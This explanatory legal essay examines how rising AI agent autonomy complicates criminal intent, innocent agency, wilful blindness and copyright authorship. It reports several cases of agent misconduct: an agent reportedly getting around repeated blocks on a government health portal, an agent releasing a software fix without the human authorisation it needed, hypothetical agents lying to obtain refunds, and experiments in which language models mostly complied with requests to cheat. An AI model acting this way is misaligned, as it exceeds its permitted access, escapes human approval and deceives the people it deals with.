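# How increasing agent autonomy shifts legal intent requirements from users to developers

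## What do intent requirements ask for, and who can satisfy them?

Many legal rules make liability depend on a person's state of mind. Theft, fraud and murder all require some kind of intent or knowledge. Lawyers call the state of mind that a crime requires its mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind". Legislators and judges developed these rules for people who choose their own actions. The rules fit AI agents badly. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal, using tools, without a person approving each step. The agent has no state of mind that a court would recognise, the person who sets the task may never learn how the agent carried it out, and the company that built the agent may never hear of the task.

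Suppose a health economist asks an agent to compile a table of prescription spending. A government statistics portal rejects the agent's requests, so the agent tries other addresses, finds one that works, and downloads files the government had never released. The economist only wanted a table, but someone may have committed a crime, because most countries criminalise accessing a computer system without authorisation.

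Something close to this happened in Australia in June 2026. *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent accessed public and non-public data on the country's Medicare portal during a health research task. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had found a way around repeated blocks, and OpenAI replied that its models "took actions we did not intend". However, Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that the site's archived code directed visitors to an address that needed no login, so the agent may not have bypassed any block. Neither side had released the activity logs when Martin wrote. In the economist's case, we assume that the access was unauthorised.

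### What the requirement is for

*Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide for lawyers on criminal liability and generative AI, explains that because a conviction can cost people their liberty, society mostly reserves it for those who did wrong deliberately. A crime therefore normally has two parts, a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind at the time. For example, a driver whose brakes fail without warning and a driver who aims at a pedestrian may both hit someone, but only the second has the culpable state of mind that justifies prison.

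State of mind also determines how much punishment is due. The same death can be murder, manslaughter or negligent homicide, depending on what the killer meant or knew.

Intent requirements also protect people whose ordinary business happens to help a criminal, which matters a great deal to technology companies. To convict someone of aiding and abetting, American prosecutors generally have to show that the helper wanted the crime to succeed, not just that they knew about it. A courier or a software company can therefore serve millions of customers without becoming an accomplice to each customer's crimes. Just Security expects developers of generative AI to benefit in the same way because their products have so many lawful uses.

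Outside criminal law, "intent" can require much less. *The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, uses the Virginia case of *Lucy v. Zehmer*, in which a man signed an agreement to sell a farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer, whatever he privately intended. Gervais and Nay conclude that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility and was never simply a description of someone's state of mind. That is easier to accept for a contract than for a prison sentence, and the same difference arises in every field where an agent acts.

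### From purpose down to negligence

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, wrote the *Model Penal Code* as a template for state legislatures. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022) says the Code's culpability provisions have influenced American criminal law more than any other part of it. These provisions rank four states of mind, and the prosecution must prove the required one for each material element of the offence. Unauthorised access has at least two such elements: using the system and lacking permission to do so. The economist may know that the agent is visiting the portal but not that permission is missing.

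A person acts with **purpose** when their "conscious object" is to do the forbidden thing or cause the forbidden result. The economist's object was a table of figures, so purpose is absent. It would be present if the instructions had said "use the public pages, and break in if they refuse," because a conditional purpose still counts as a purpose under the Code.

**Knowledge** means being aware that one's conduct is of the forbidden kind or that the relevant circumstances exist. For results, it means being aware that they are practically certain. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists also counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe the opposite. If the economist watched the agent's log, saw a dozen refusals and then a download from an odd address, and let the agent continue, a jury could find knowledge from that moment. Reading the log only the next morning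 would not show that the economist knew what the agent was doing overnight.

**Recklessness** is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, where ignoring it is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. An economist whose agent bypassed a login page last week, and who runs it again with no new limits, is probably reckless. It is less clear whether someone with only a vague sense that agents sometimes misbehave is reckless too. The Code refers to a risk that the particular element exists or will result, which suggests a risk of unauthorised access, not of mishaps in general. Many prosecutions will probably depend on how specific the defendant's awareness has to be.

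**Negligence** doesn't require the person to be aware of the risk. It requires that they should have noticed it, and that failing to do so was a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. Because the deviation must be gross, criminal negligence is harder to prove than civil negligence, where an ordinary lapse of reasonable care is enough. What a reasonable person should know about agents changes with the news. An economist who set such a task in early 2025 had a better excuse than one who does so after the Australian story.

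Proof of a higher state of mind always satisfies a requirement for a lower one. If a statute doesn't specify a state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness, so negligence is enough only if the legislature provided for it. For many offences, then, an agent case depends on whether a person saw the risk and went ahead. OpenAI's statement about the Medicare portal does not settle that question, because "did not intend" rules out purpose but not recklessness or negligence.

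Strict liability requires no intent, knowledge or carelessness. The Code confines it mainly to minor offences, which it calls violations, and to offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly meant to impose it. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, part of that state's criminal code, similarly requires one of the four states of mind for murder, felonies and misdemeanours, but may require none for a violation. If unauthorised access were a strict liability offence, the economist's good faith would be no defence, but a court would still have to decide whether the download was the economist's act.

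### Proving a state of mind from conduct

Nobody can observe an intention, and defendants seldom confess to one, so juries infer wilfulness from the facts. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about a bank's failure to report large cash withdrawals, the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted that wilfulness can rarely be proved directly.

Two American prosecutions illustrate the kind of facts that bear on intent. Employees of Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited prostitution advertisements to remove explicit wording and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. Two officers pleaded guilty and juries convicted three more. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave those pharmacies the same service as its other customers, and the Department of Justice dropped the case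 four days into the trial. Just Security identifies three differences in conduct: how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and how far the company had shaped its business around them. The department never explained why it dropped the FedEx case, so these distinctions are an informed reading of the two cases, not a rule set by a court.

This method of proof can fail when an agent does the acting. Courts have long treated persistence as a sign of purpose, particularly when someone keeps adapting to obstacles, as Gervais and Nay point out. A person who tried address after address on a portal that had refused a dozen times would struggle to call it an accident. The agent's log looks the same and would normally be good evidence of intent, but the people behind the agent may not have had that purpose.

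*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body, grew out of discussions with more than 20 members of the country's legal community. It cautions that the written explanations many agents give of their reasoning are generated text and may not accurately record how the agent reached its decision. A prosecutor who treats such an explanation as a confession could therefore be misled. Evidence about the humans is likely to be more useful, such as the wording of the request, the permissions somebody switched on, and the test results that a developer read before release.

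### How a company comes to know something

Most developers and many users of agents are companies, which, like the agents themselves, have no minds. Courts can still convict companies through attribution, a legal rule under which one actor's conduct or state of mind counts as another's.

US federal courts attribute to a company whatever its employees know within the scope of their jobs, however junior they are. English criminal law traditionally attributed to a company only the state of mind of the few people who counted as its "directing mind and will". In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that the manager of one supermarket was not among them, and Tesco escaped conviction for a mispriced packet of washing powder. This rule favoured large companies, where senior people are furthest from daily operations. Parliament began to loosen the rule in 2023 by making companies liable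 for economic crimes that their senior managers commit.

In *Bank of New England*, the courts went further than either approach by adding up what several employees knew. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer cashed several cheques at once at the same branch, each for less than $10,000 but together worth more. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and the bank did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that this would convict it merely for poor internal communication. The First Circuit rejected the objection, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among employees and should not be able to plead innocence because no single employee knew every part.

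The jury acquitted McDonough, acquitted the two head tellers of aiding and abetting, and convicted the bank on all 31 remaining counts. So a company can be guilty of a crime that requires wilfulness even when the jury acquits every individual defendant.

But the judge let the jury combine only what the employees knew. To find wilfulness, the jury needed either an employee who had wilfully failed to file a report or "flagrant organizational indifference" by the bank, which it could judge from how the bank trained and supervised its staff and responded to warnings. There was also evidence that an employee had acted wilfully. A former teller testified that a head teller had once deliberately left a report unfiled because McDonough was "a good customer".

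Corporate liability does show, as Gervais and Nay argue, that the law can separate intent from individual psychology when it has good reason to, but everything in the bank's collective knowledge had been in some person's head. If an agent found the unprotected address on the portal and no employee ever saw it, there is no employee knowledge of it to attribute to the company. The agent doesn't count as an employee either. Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for an employee's wrong even when the employer is not personally at fault. According to Solicitors Journal's summary, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of practitioners and academics, said in a July 2026 statement that the doctrines of vicarious liability are hard to apply directly to an AI system. An employer can still be liable for what a human employee does with one. Organisational indifference seems a more promising basis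 for liability, because a prosecutor can show it from the company's own choices about testing and monitoring.

### User, deployer, developer

IMDA lists six kinds of actor who may be involved with an agent, including the firm that trains the underlying model, suppliers of tools and platforms, the business that deploys the agent, and the individual who uses it. Three roles are enough for most purposes. The developer trains or builds the model or the agent. The deployer puts the agent into service, and is often a business that did not build it. The user gives the agent its task. One company can hold more than one role, as when a developer sells its agent directly to the public.

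The developer, the deployer and the economist can know very different things. The developer has the most influence over the agent's general behavior and may have seen it get around restrictions in testing, but has little idea what any given customer will ask it to do. The deployer knows the setting and controls which systems the agent can reach. The economist knows the task and quite possibly nothing else. Each has part of what would make up a guilty mind, but the three are separate legal persons, so a court cannot combine those parts under the reasoning in *Bank of New England*, which pooled the knowledge of one company's employees.

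### How much the human still decides

Autonomy is the share of decisions about means and sub-goals that the agent makes without a human. As it increases, the user's piece shrinks. Researchers have measured automation on graded scales for decades, beginning with a ten-level scale for operating undersea vehicles remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels for AI agents by the role left to the user. It follows one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI, through all five. Its examples include the obstacle that matters in the economist's case, a source that the agent cannot freely open.

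| Level and role of the user | What the human still decides | When a source is locked |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The plan, and whether each action goes ahead | The user meets the obstacle and deals with it |
| 2. Collaborator | The plan, jointly with the agent; the user can take over any of the work | The agent reports a paywall and the user decides what to do |
| 3. Consultant | Direction, preferences and changes to the plan | The agent asks the user for sign-in details |
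| 4. Approver | Which actions need approval, and whether to give it | The agent asks for login details and otherwise skips the source |
| 5. Observer | The original request, and whether to use the emergency off-switch | The agent keeps trying, or changes its approach to avoid the obstacle |

Up to level 3, the user learns of the locked door, and a user who then tells the agent to find another way in has the required state of mind. At level 5, the user intends the goal but none of the steps the agent takes to reach it.

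Level 4 is awkward because what the user knows depends on whether the agent classes a step as consequential enough to ask about. Feng and colleagues admit that this may be hard to do reliably. They also worry that users will approve requests without reading them. If a user has already approved dozens of requests that morning, another approval is weak evidence that they knew what they were approving.

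An agent may also bypass an approval step. A member of the IMDA group described an agent that had fixed a bug in a company's software and needed authorisation from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a workaround and released the fix without authorisation, so an agent built to operate at level 4 operated at level 5 for that step.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a deliberate design decision, separate from its capability, because a developer can always make a very capable agent stop and ask. Morris and colleagues link the two, suggesting that higher levels of autonomy arrive as capabilities progress, according to the comparison of published scales in *Defining AI Agents* (2026). The disagreement matters legally because, if autonomy is a choice, releasing a level 5 agent is a human act, and a court can ask what the people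 who released it knew about the risks. I think Feng and colleagues have the stronger argument for any product with adjustable autonomy settings, though deployers and users often control those settings too and so share in the choice. Choosing a level of autonomy is also very different from knowing about a particular download.

### No mind to point to

An agent cannot itself be a defendant under current law. The *Model Penal Code* defines a "person" to include human beings and, where relevant, corporations and unincorporated associations, but it does not list software. According to Solicitors Journal, only a legal person can hold legally relevant intent in most jurisdictions, so liability for what an agent does has to attach to a legal person behind the agent.

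Intent is fairly easy to establish when the agent does what it was told, and IMDA describes courts as able to "look through" the agent to whoever gave the instruction. It is harder when the agent departs from the instruction or carries it out in a way nobody expected, because there may be no human or corporate intention behind the specific act. A court can look for the required state of mind in a real person or company, such as an engineer who had seen the agent break into things before. It can also attribute that state of mind to someone, for instance through innocent agency, the rule that a person who commits a crime through someone or something incapable of guilt is the principal offender. Or the legislature can remove the requirement, by imposing strict liability or, as the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin prefer, by holding people to objective standards of behaviour. If none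 of these works, there is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person meets the conditions of liability or blame.

Lawyers disagree about how large that gap is, partly because they are considering different bodies of law. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that English law can largely cope without a special regime for AI. That conclusion concerns private law, where a victim can often sue for negligence without proving that anyone intended anything. It does not carry over to fraud or to most serious crimes. It may also become harder to trace any decision other than the user's request. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on a task that one agent distributes among thousands of others, after which no human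 can easily reconstruct who, or what, decided each step.

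## When is an agent only its user's instrument?

Suppose a man sends a six-year-old into a shop to fetch a coat, falsely telling her that it belongs to him. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, the man is guilty of theft even though he never touched the coat, and the child is not. The same doctrine is the obvious way to convict a user for what an AI agent did, and it works when the user wanted the crime. But most users only want a result and leave the agent to work out how to get it.

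### Acting through an innocent

The prosecutor must first show that someone incapable of guilt carried out the forbidden act. In England, this covers children under ten, people who were insane at the time, and anyone who lacked the state of mind the crime requires. The prosecutor must then show that the defendant caused the act and had that state of mind. If so, the defendant is as guilty as if they had carried it out themselves.

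*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies the rule to AI agents and draws on two English cases. In *Saunders and Archer*, from the sixteenth century, a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and passed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder, although his wife had handed the child the apple. In *Cogan and Leak* (1976), Leak, knowing his wife did not consent, persuaded a drunken friend, Cogan, to have sex with her. The Court of Appeal quashed Cogan's conviction for rape because he might have believed she consented, but it upheld Leak's.

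An AI agent easily qualifies as the innocent party under the doctrine of innocent agency. A court may not need the doctrine, because the law treats software as property, which can't be innocent or guilty. Either way, the case depends on what the user intended. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that an agent's own choice of means separates the user's intention from the act and so obscures the intent a prosecutor has to prove. Sometimes the user had no such intent, and laws that bar defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy don't change that.

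### Choosing not to know

Some users will suspect what their agent is doing and prefer not to find out. Courts can treat that as knowledge under the doctrine of wilful blindness. The leading American definition comes from the US Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a patent dispute about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a rival's fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy. The lawyer found nothing, and Pentalpha went ahead.

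The Court required that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha met both requirements, and the Court could think of no reason for not informing the lawyer except to create "plausible deniability". The Court rejected the lower court's looser test of "deliberate indifference" to a known risk because that test required no active effort to stay ignorant. Although this was a civil case, the Court took the doctrine from criminal law, where nearly every federal appeals court already used it.

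Justice Kennedy wrote in dissent that someone can think a thing highly probable and still conclude that it isn't so, in which case they don't know it. He also doubted that wilful blindness is always as bad as knowledge, since that may depend on why the person stayed blind. A user whose agent sends 400 emails a day has a good reason not to read them.

The wilful blindness test fits AI agents awkwardly because it concerns a fact that already exists. When a user types an instruction, the agent hasn't lied to anyone yet, so the user can only be aware of a risk that it will, which is recklessness. The test is more useful once the agent is at work. A user who suspects that the outbox contains lies and switches off notifications has taken a deliberate step to avoid finding out, but a user who just never opens the outbox probably hasn't.

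### When the guilty mind and the act come apart

The guilty mind has to coincide with the act, but an agent may tell a lie days or months after the user's last decision. This delay doesn't matter if the user wanted the lie when giving the instruction, because the instruction is the user's act and the intent accompanied it. Similarly, someone who mails a poisoned cake is a murderer even if they are asleep when the victim eats it.

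The harder case is the user who meant no harm when giving an instruction but later learns that it caused some. Being pleased about the harm afterwards does not make the original instruction a crime. English courts have found two ways to impose liability when the guilty state of mind comes after the original act. In *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969), a driver stopped his car on a constable's foot, perhaps by accident, and then refused to move it. The court treated the episode as one continuing act, which became an assault once he decided to leave the car there. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep holding a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room to go back to sleep. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had started the danger and did nothing once he knew about it.

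A user who discovers that their agent is deceiving people and lets it continue closely resembles Miller. But in both cases, the harm was still going on when the defendant found out. An agent can send a false email in a second, so it may be too late to stop the harm by the time the user reads it.

### One refund, five instructions

A café owner has bought forty chairs for £2,000. They arrived in good condition, but the owner no longer wants them. The supplier normally gives refunds only for faulty goods, though it sometimes makes exceptions for regular customers. The owner's agent emails the supplier to say that the chairs have cracked legs, and the supplier refunds the money. Fraud generally requires a false statement, knowledge that it is false (or, in many courts, recklessness about whether it is true), and an intention to gain by it. In each version of the story below, the agent tells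 this same lie, but the owner's instruction is different.

In the simplest version, the owner tells the agent to say that the chairs are cracked. The chat log proves the owner's purpose, and the agent is an instrument even if it waits three days to send the email. The instrument account fails only for acts the agent adds, such as breaking into the supplier's accounts system to approve the claim. Krook cites a 1985 case about human accomplices to suggest that a user who intends one crime is liable for a larger one of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016) and held that foresight is only evidence of intent. The owner is guilty of fraud, but a conviction for the break-in would probably require proof that the owner intended that too, even if only as a fallback.

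Suppose the owner only hints: "They just pay out for broken chairs. I wouldn't be upset if ours turned out to be broken." A prosecutor can still argue purpose, but the jury has to infer it, and the owner will say the remark was a joke or a hope. The agent's reading of the hint proves little, because what matters is what the owner meant. If the jury accepts that the owner was asking for a lie, the agent is as much an instrument as before. The prosecution's case is much stronger if the owner also turned off the copies of outgoing emails.

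Most people would set only the goal: "Get me a refund for the chairs." An owner who does this has no purpose to deceive, and has knowledge only if practically certain that the agent would lie. The owner may be reckless if, say, the same agent had invented a fault the month before. Without one of these mental states, the doctrine of innocent agency does not apply, because the person behind the innocent actor has no guilty mind. Krook reaches the same result for a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later finds that it has set up a pyramid scheme. That seems right for an open-ended goal, but a goal can also be evidence of a guilty mind. If the supplier had already written that it would never refund undamaged chairs, and the owner then told the agent to get the money anyway, it would be hard to see what honest method the owner had in mind.

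In the next case, the owner sets the goal and forbids lying, but the agent lies anyway. Unless the prohibition was a sham, the owner neither intended the lie nor knew of it. Recklessness is also hard to prove, because the owner saw the risk and tried to prevent it. A prosecutor would need to show that the owner knew this agent ignored such instructions. The owner might be negligent for letting the agent send emails that nobody checked, but negligence isn't enough for fraud. It also makes little sense to call the agent the owner's instrument when it did what the owner had forbidden. If the owner later reads the email and keeps the money, that is a new decision made with full knowledge, and it may create separate liability.

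In the final case, the owner sets up a standing agent in January to recover money from suppliers and leaves it running. In May, it lies about the chairs. The owner hadn't bought them in January, so the owner had no intent about them when giving the original instruction. A prosecutor's proof would depend on what happened in between. If a different supplier complained in February about an invented fault and the owner did nothing, the owner was probably reckless from then on. Hiding later complaints in an unread folder would be a deliberate step to avoid learning about the lies already sent.

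In *People v. Knoller*, a California case that Just Security discusses, Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two large dogs that had been involved in about 30 incidents of threatening people and other dogs or running out of control. People told her to muzzle and train them, and she admitted that she wasn't strong enough to hold them. She ignored the warnings and kept walking the dogs unmuzzled through her apartment building until they killed a neighbour. The state's highest court held that murder could rest on her awareness that she was endangering someone's life, even if she didn't wish to harm anyone. Awareness of a risk can be enough for that kind of murder, but where fraud requires knowledge that the statement was false, months of carelessness by the agent's owner would not be enough. Nor could the prosecutor treat the agent as the owner's instrument, because the owner never instructed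 it to tell the lie. The prosecutor would have to rely on the owner's failure to switch the agent off, and the common law is reluctant to punish people for failing to act.

### Do people use vague goals to keep their distance?

An owner who sets only a goal may be honest, or may be hoping for a lie without having to ask for one. Experimental evidence suggests that many people do the latter. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments on what people ask machines to do for them. In the first two studies, participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, whatever the die had shown. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a simple program, and the researchers varied how they could instruct it.

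| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each roll | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Chose among three sets of example reports: accurate, sometimes inflated, or all sixes | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

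The dial measure somewhat overstates how much people cheated, because Köbis and colleagues counted anyone who moved the dial even one notch from full accuracy as a partial cheater. Still, the pattern was nearly identical in the second study, where participants could choose whether to delegate.

Köbis and colleagues then let people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a language model. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad." This is nearly the same as the café owner's hint. Participants classified about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and they asked for no more cheating from machines than from humans. In a further study using a tax task, participants declared their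 earnings and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. They asked for slightly more cheating from machines in this task, intending them to declare 83% of the income on average, compared with 85% for human agents.

When the instructions called for outright cheating, human agents complied with roughly 25% to 40% of requests, even though refusing cost them money. The language models complied with about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all released in 2023 or 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to what current agents would do.

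The dial result is less of a problem for criminal law than it seems. Participants had no honest way to earn more from a die roll, so turning the dial to "maximize profit" was a request for false reports, and a jury could infer purpose from the setting alone. Being vague may have made them feel better, but it would not have been much of a defence. Asking an agent to get a refund is different because people can get refunds honestly. A user who hopes the agent will lie and one who expects it to send a polite email can type the same instruction, and their logs will look identical. The experiments suggest that the first kind of user could be common, but a criminal court needs proof of the particular defendant's intent.

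Köbis and colleagues also added warnings to the models' instructions and found that wording and position mattered. After a general reminder about fairness and integrity, three of the four models still mostly cheated in the die-roll task. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's own message, worked best. An owner who writes "do not say that any chair is damaged" has therefore taken a better precaution than one who writes "be honest", and has left better evidence of good faith.

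### The responsibility gap, and a reply

If the owner is honest and the agent lies anyway, perhaps nobody is to blame. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines which learn would make this common. In his view, it is fair to hold someone responsible only if they have control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what it will do, and so has control and is responsible for how it is used. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. A learning machine changes its own behaviour after it leaves the factory, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.

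Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and adjusts itself. It strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, because the lift had altered its own program since it was built. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame people for machines they can't control, and unrealistic to give the machines up. Even if the café owner's agent has learned nothing since its release, the owner can't predict how it will try to get the refund.

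One reply is that delegating is itself an act the person controls. The owner chose to let an agent that might lie deal with the supplier. Matthias comes close to this view when he says that an operator accepts responsibility by putting a machine into operation, but he limits this to machines that work as specified. In a footnote, he dismisses the objection that we can predict learning machines statistically. He says that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't rule out errors or help to assign responsibility.

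The gap argument is weakest here, at least as a claim about law, because criminal law often blames people for ignoring risks. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend doesn't know that a car is coming, but can still be reckless. So an agent's unpredictability does not by itself excuse its user.

But this reply makes the owner answerable only for taking a risk, which falls short of intent and isn't enough for crimes that require purpose or knowledge. The risk also has to be unjustifiable, and asking an agent with a good record to request a refund is sensible. A criminal court would therefore find no culpable choice in most everyday delegation, and Matthias's gap remains when the agent occasionally lies.

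### Would new offences catch ordinary users?

Krook wants to close the gap with new offences. He worries about an agent that plans a crime and hires people, whom he calls taskers, to carry out the physical parts. The website RentAHuman already lets agents advertise jobs, including one to bring a cold Pepsi to a man outside a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30. Krook imagines an agent splitting a terrorist attack into errands such as buying fertiliser, renting storage space and getting tickets to a match. Each tasker would be an innocent agent, and responsibility would normally pass to whoever coordinated them. Here the coordinator is software, so if its user meant no harm, there is nobody for responsibility to pass to.

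To measure the problem, Krook works through five scenarios and assesses the liability of four parties in each (user, agent, developer and tasker). Of the 20 outcomes, one is clear liability, ten are possible liability and nine are no liability. This count exaggerates the liability gap because five of the nine outcomes with no liability are for the agent, which can never be liable. The agent's lack of liability hardly matters when, for example, a user deliberately has it rob a bank.

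Krook's boldest proposal for users is strict liability for risks that are common knowledge. This would punish ordinary use. Everyone now knows that agents sometimes say false things, so the café owner who forbade lying would be a criminal the first time the agent disobeyed. Krook himself discusses common knowledge under negligence, where it helps to decide what an ordinary person should have foreseen. If common knowledge were used only for that purpose, an owner who took sensible precautions would be excused.

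Krook also suggests a law modelled on Britain's Animals Act 1971, with the user as the agent's "keeper", strictly liable if they knew it was dangerous. This sorts the refund cases better, because the owner who ignored February's complaint would be liable and the owner whose agent had a clean record would not. But the Animals Act makes keepers pay compensation and doesn't send them to prison, and strict liability is much easier to defend when prison isn't a possible penalty. A lot would also depend on which agents count as dangerous. Krook's examples include open-source models that nobody has tested to a proper standard, so the law could cover a hobbyist using one for something harmless.

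Krook's third idea, an offence of knowingly bypassing an agent's safety guardrails, would not affect most users because it requires a deliberate act. He concedes that it could cover researchers who test those guardrails for good reasons. An exception for them, or a requirement that the user meant to commit a further crime, would mostly solve this. But the offence would not address the café owner's problem, since the owner never bypassed any guardrails.

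Krook starts from the existing rule that a helper must know the essential facts of the crime to be liable, which protects the tasker carrying the Pepsi. He would add a duty for taskers to take reasonable care when working for agents, so someone asked by an agent to accept a huge transfer of money would have to make enquiries first. That duty is reasonable for jobs that look suspicious, but it would achieve little against a plot divided well among taskers, because even a careful tasker couldn't find out what a stranger wants with one backpack.

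Krook's conclusion also extends strict liability for common-knowledge risks to taskers. It suits them least, since they usually know less than anyone else involved. Krook himself observes that when the user is anonymous, the tasker may be the only person the police can find, and that the police will be tempted to pursue the tasker instead. Mukherjee and Chang describe the same tendency to blame the nearest human, however little that person controlled. A strict liability offence would remove taskers' main protection, which is that they didn't know what they were part of.

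## Who is the author when the agent makes the creative choices?

The café owner now asks an AI agent to make a poster for a weekly jazz night. The agent picks a style, draws a saxophonist on a fire escape, chooses the lettering and sends the file to a printer. Later, a bar across the street copies the picture for its own jazz night. The owner can use copyright law to stop the bar only if the picture has an author.

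Copyright is the exclusive right to copy, sell and adapt a work, and it normally belongs first to the author. In the United States, it arises as soon as someone fixes an original work in a lasting form, and it usually lasts until 70 years after the author's death. Anyone may use a work that never had an author. In the refund cases, the owner wanted to show that the agent acted alone, but here the owner wants to show the opposite. (Whether the poster itself infringes someone else's copyright is a separate question with different rules.)

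### Wanting a picture is not making one

Directing someone else to make a work does not make a person its author, even though a man who sends a child to fetch someone else's coat is the thief. A collector who asks a painter for a harbour at dawn, and rejects three drafts before accepting the fourth, is not the painting's author. Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular words, lines or notes, but not the idea behind them. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), the US Supreme Court described the author as, generally, the person who translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression.

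A person can be the author of a work that someone else physically produces, if the other person adds nothing creative. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man gave a printer a collection of maps and exact directions for combining them. A federal appeals court held that he could be the author because the printer had only transcribed what he specified.

An author also doesn't have to intend every detail. Jackson Pollock couldn't predict where each drop of paint would land, but he has a good claim to authorship because he chose the colours and the layers and moved his own arm. Authorship therefore depends on control over the expression, which is different from mens rea. A café owner who can picture the finished poster perfectly may have no claim to it without that control.

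### A machine named as author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system called the Creativity Machine, which produced a picture he titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". In 2019, he applied to register it with the US Copyright Office, naming the machine as sole author and himself as owner. The Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

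The Copyright Act of 1976 doesn't define "author", so the court examined how the rest of the Act uses the word. Under the Act, authors own property, sign documents, have nationalities, die, and leave widows and children. Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions, but machines "lack minds and do not intend anything". The court did not treat any one of these features as essential, noting that married women in the nineteenth century were authors even though the law barred them from owning their copyrights. But it held that the Act as a whole requires a human author.

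Thaler also argued that he was the author because the machine was his employee, and American law treats an employer as the author of what its staff create at work. The court answered that this rule only passes on authorship that began with a human, and this work had no human author.

The court's history of the word "author" relied partly on a commission that Congress created in 1974 to study computers and copyright. The commission compared a computer to a camera or a typewriter, "capable of doing only what it is directed to do". That description poorly fits an agent that decides to put a saxophonist on a fire escape. But the agent's independence doesn't help the café owner, because the less the agent follows human direction, the harder it is to credit a human with the picture.

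The D.C. Circuit refused to rehear the case in May 2025, and none of its judges asked for a vote. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal without comment on 2 March 2026, according to Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The appeals court's ruling therefore stands, but the Supreme Court has not endorsed it.

The ruling also leaves open whether a person can be the author because they built or used the machine. Thaler had done both, so he could have claimed authorship as developer and as user. But he had told the Copyright Office that the machine worked autonomously, and he first argued that he was the author himself in the district court. The appeals court did not consider this argument because he had raised it too late. It did say that an author could be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence".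 Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary on the case, predicts that the human-author rule will therefore have little practical effect, because applicants can name a person as the author. This prediction underestimates how closely the Copyright Office checks what that person did.

### Why the Copyright Office thinks prompts are not enough

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) concludes that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to be its authors. It likens prompts to instructions to a commissioned artist, which convey ideas and leave the artist to express them.

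To illustrate the point, the Office prompted Google's Gemini for an image of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt added more than a dozen details about lighting, focus and composition. Gemini included the glasses and the pipe but left out the highly detailed wood. It also had to fill in details the prompt didn't specify, including the cat's breed, pose and expression, and it added a human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt produced a very different cat when the Office ran it again.

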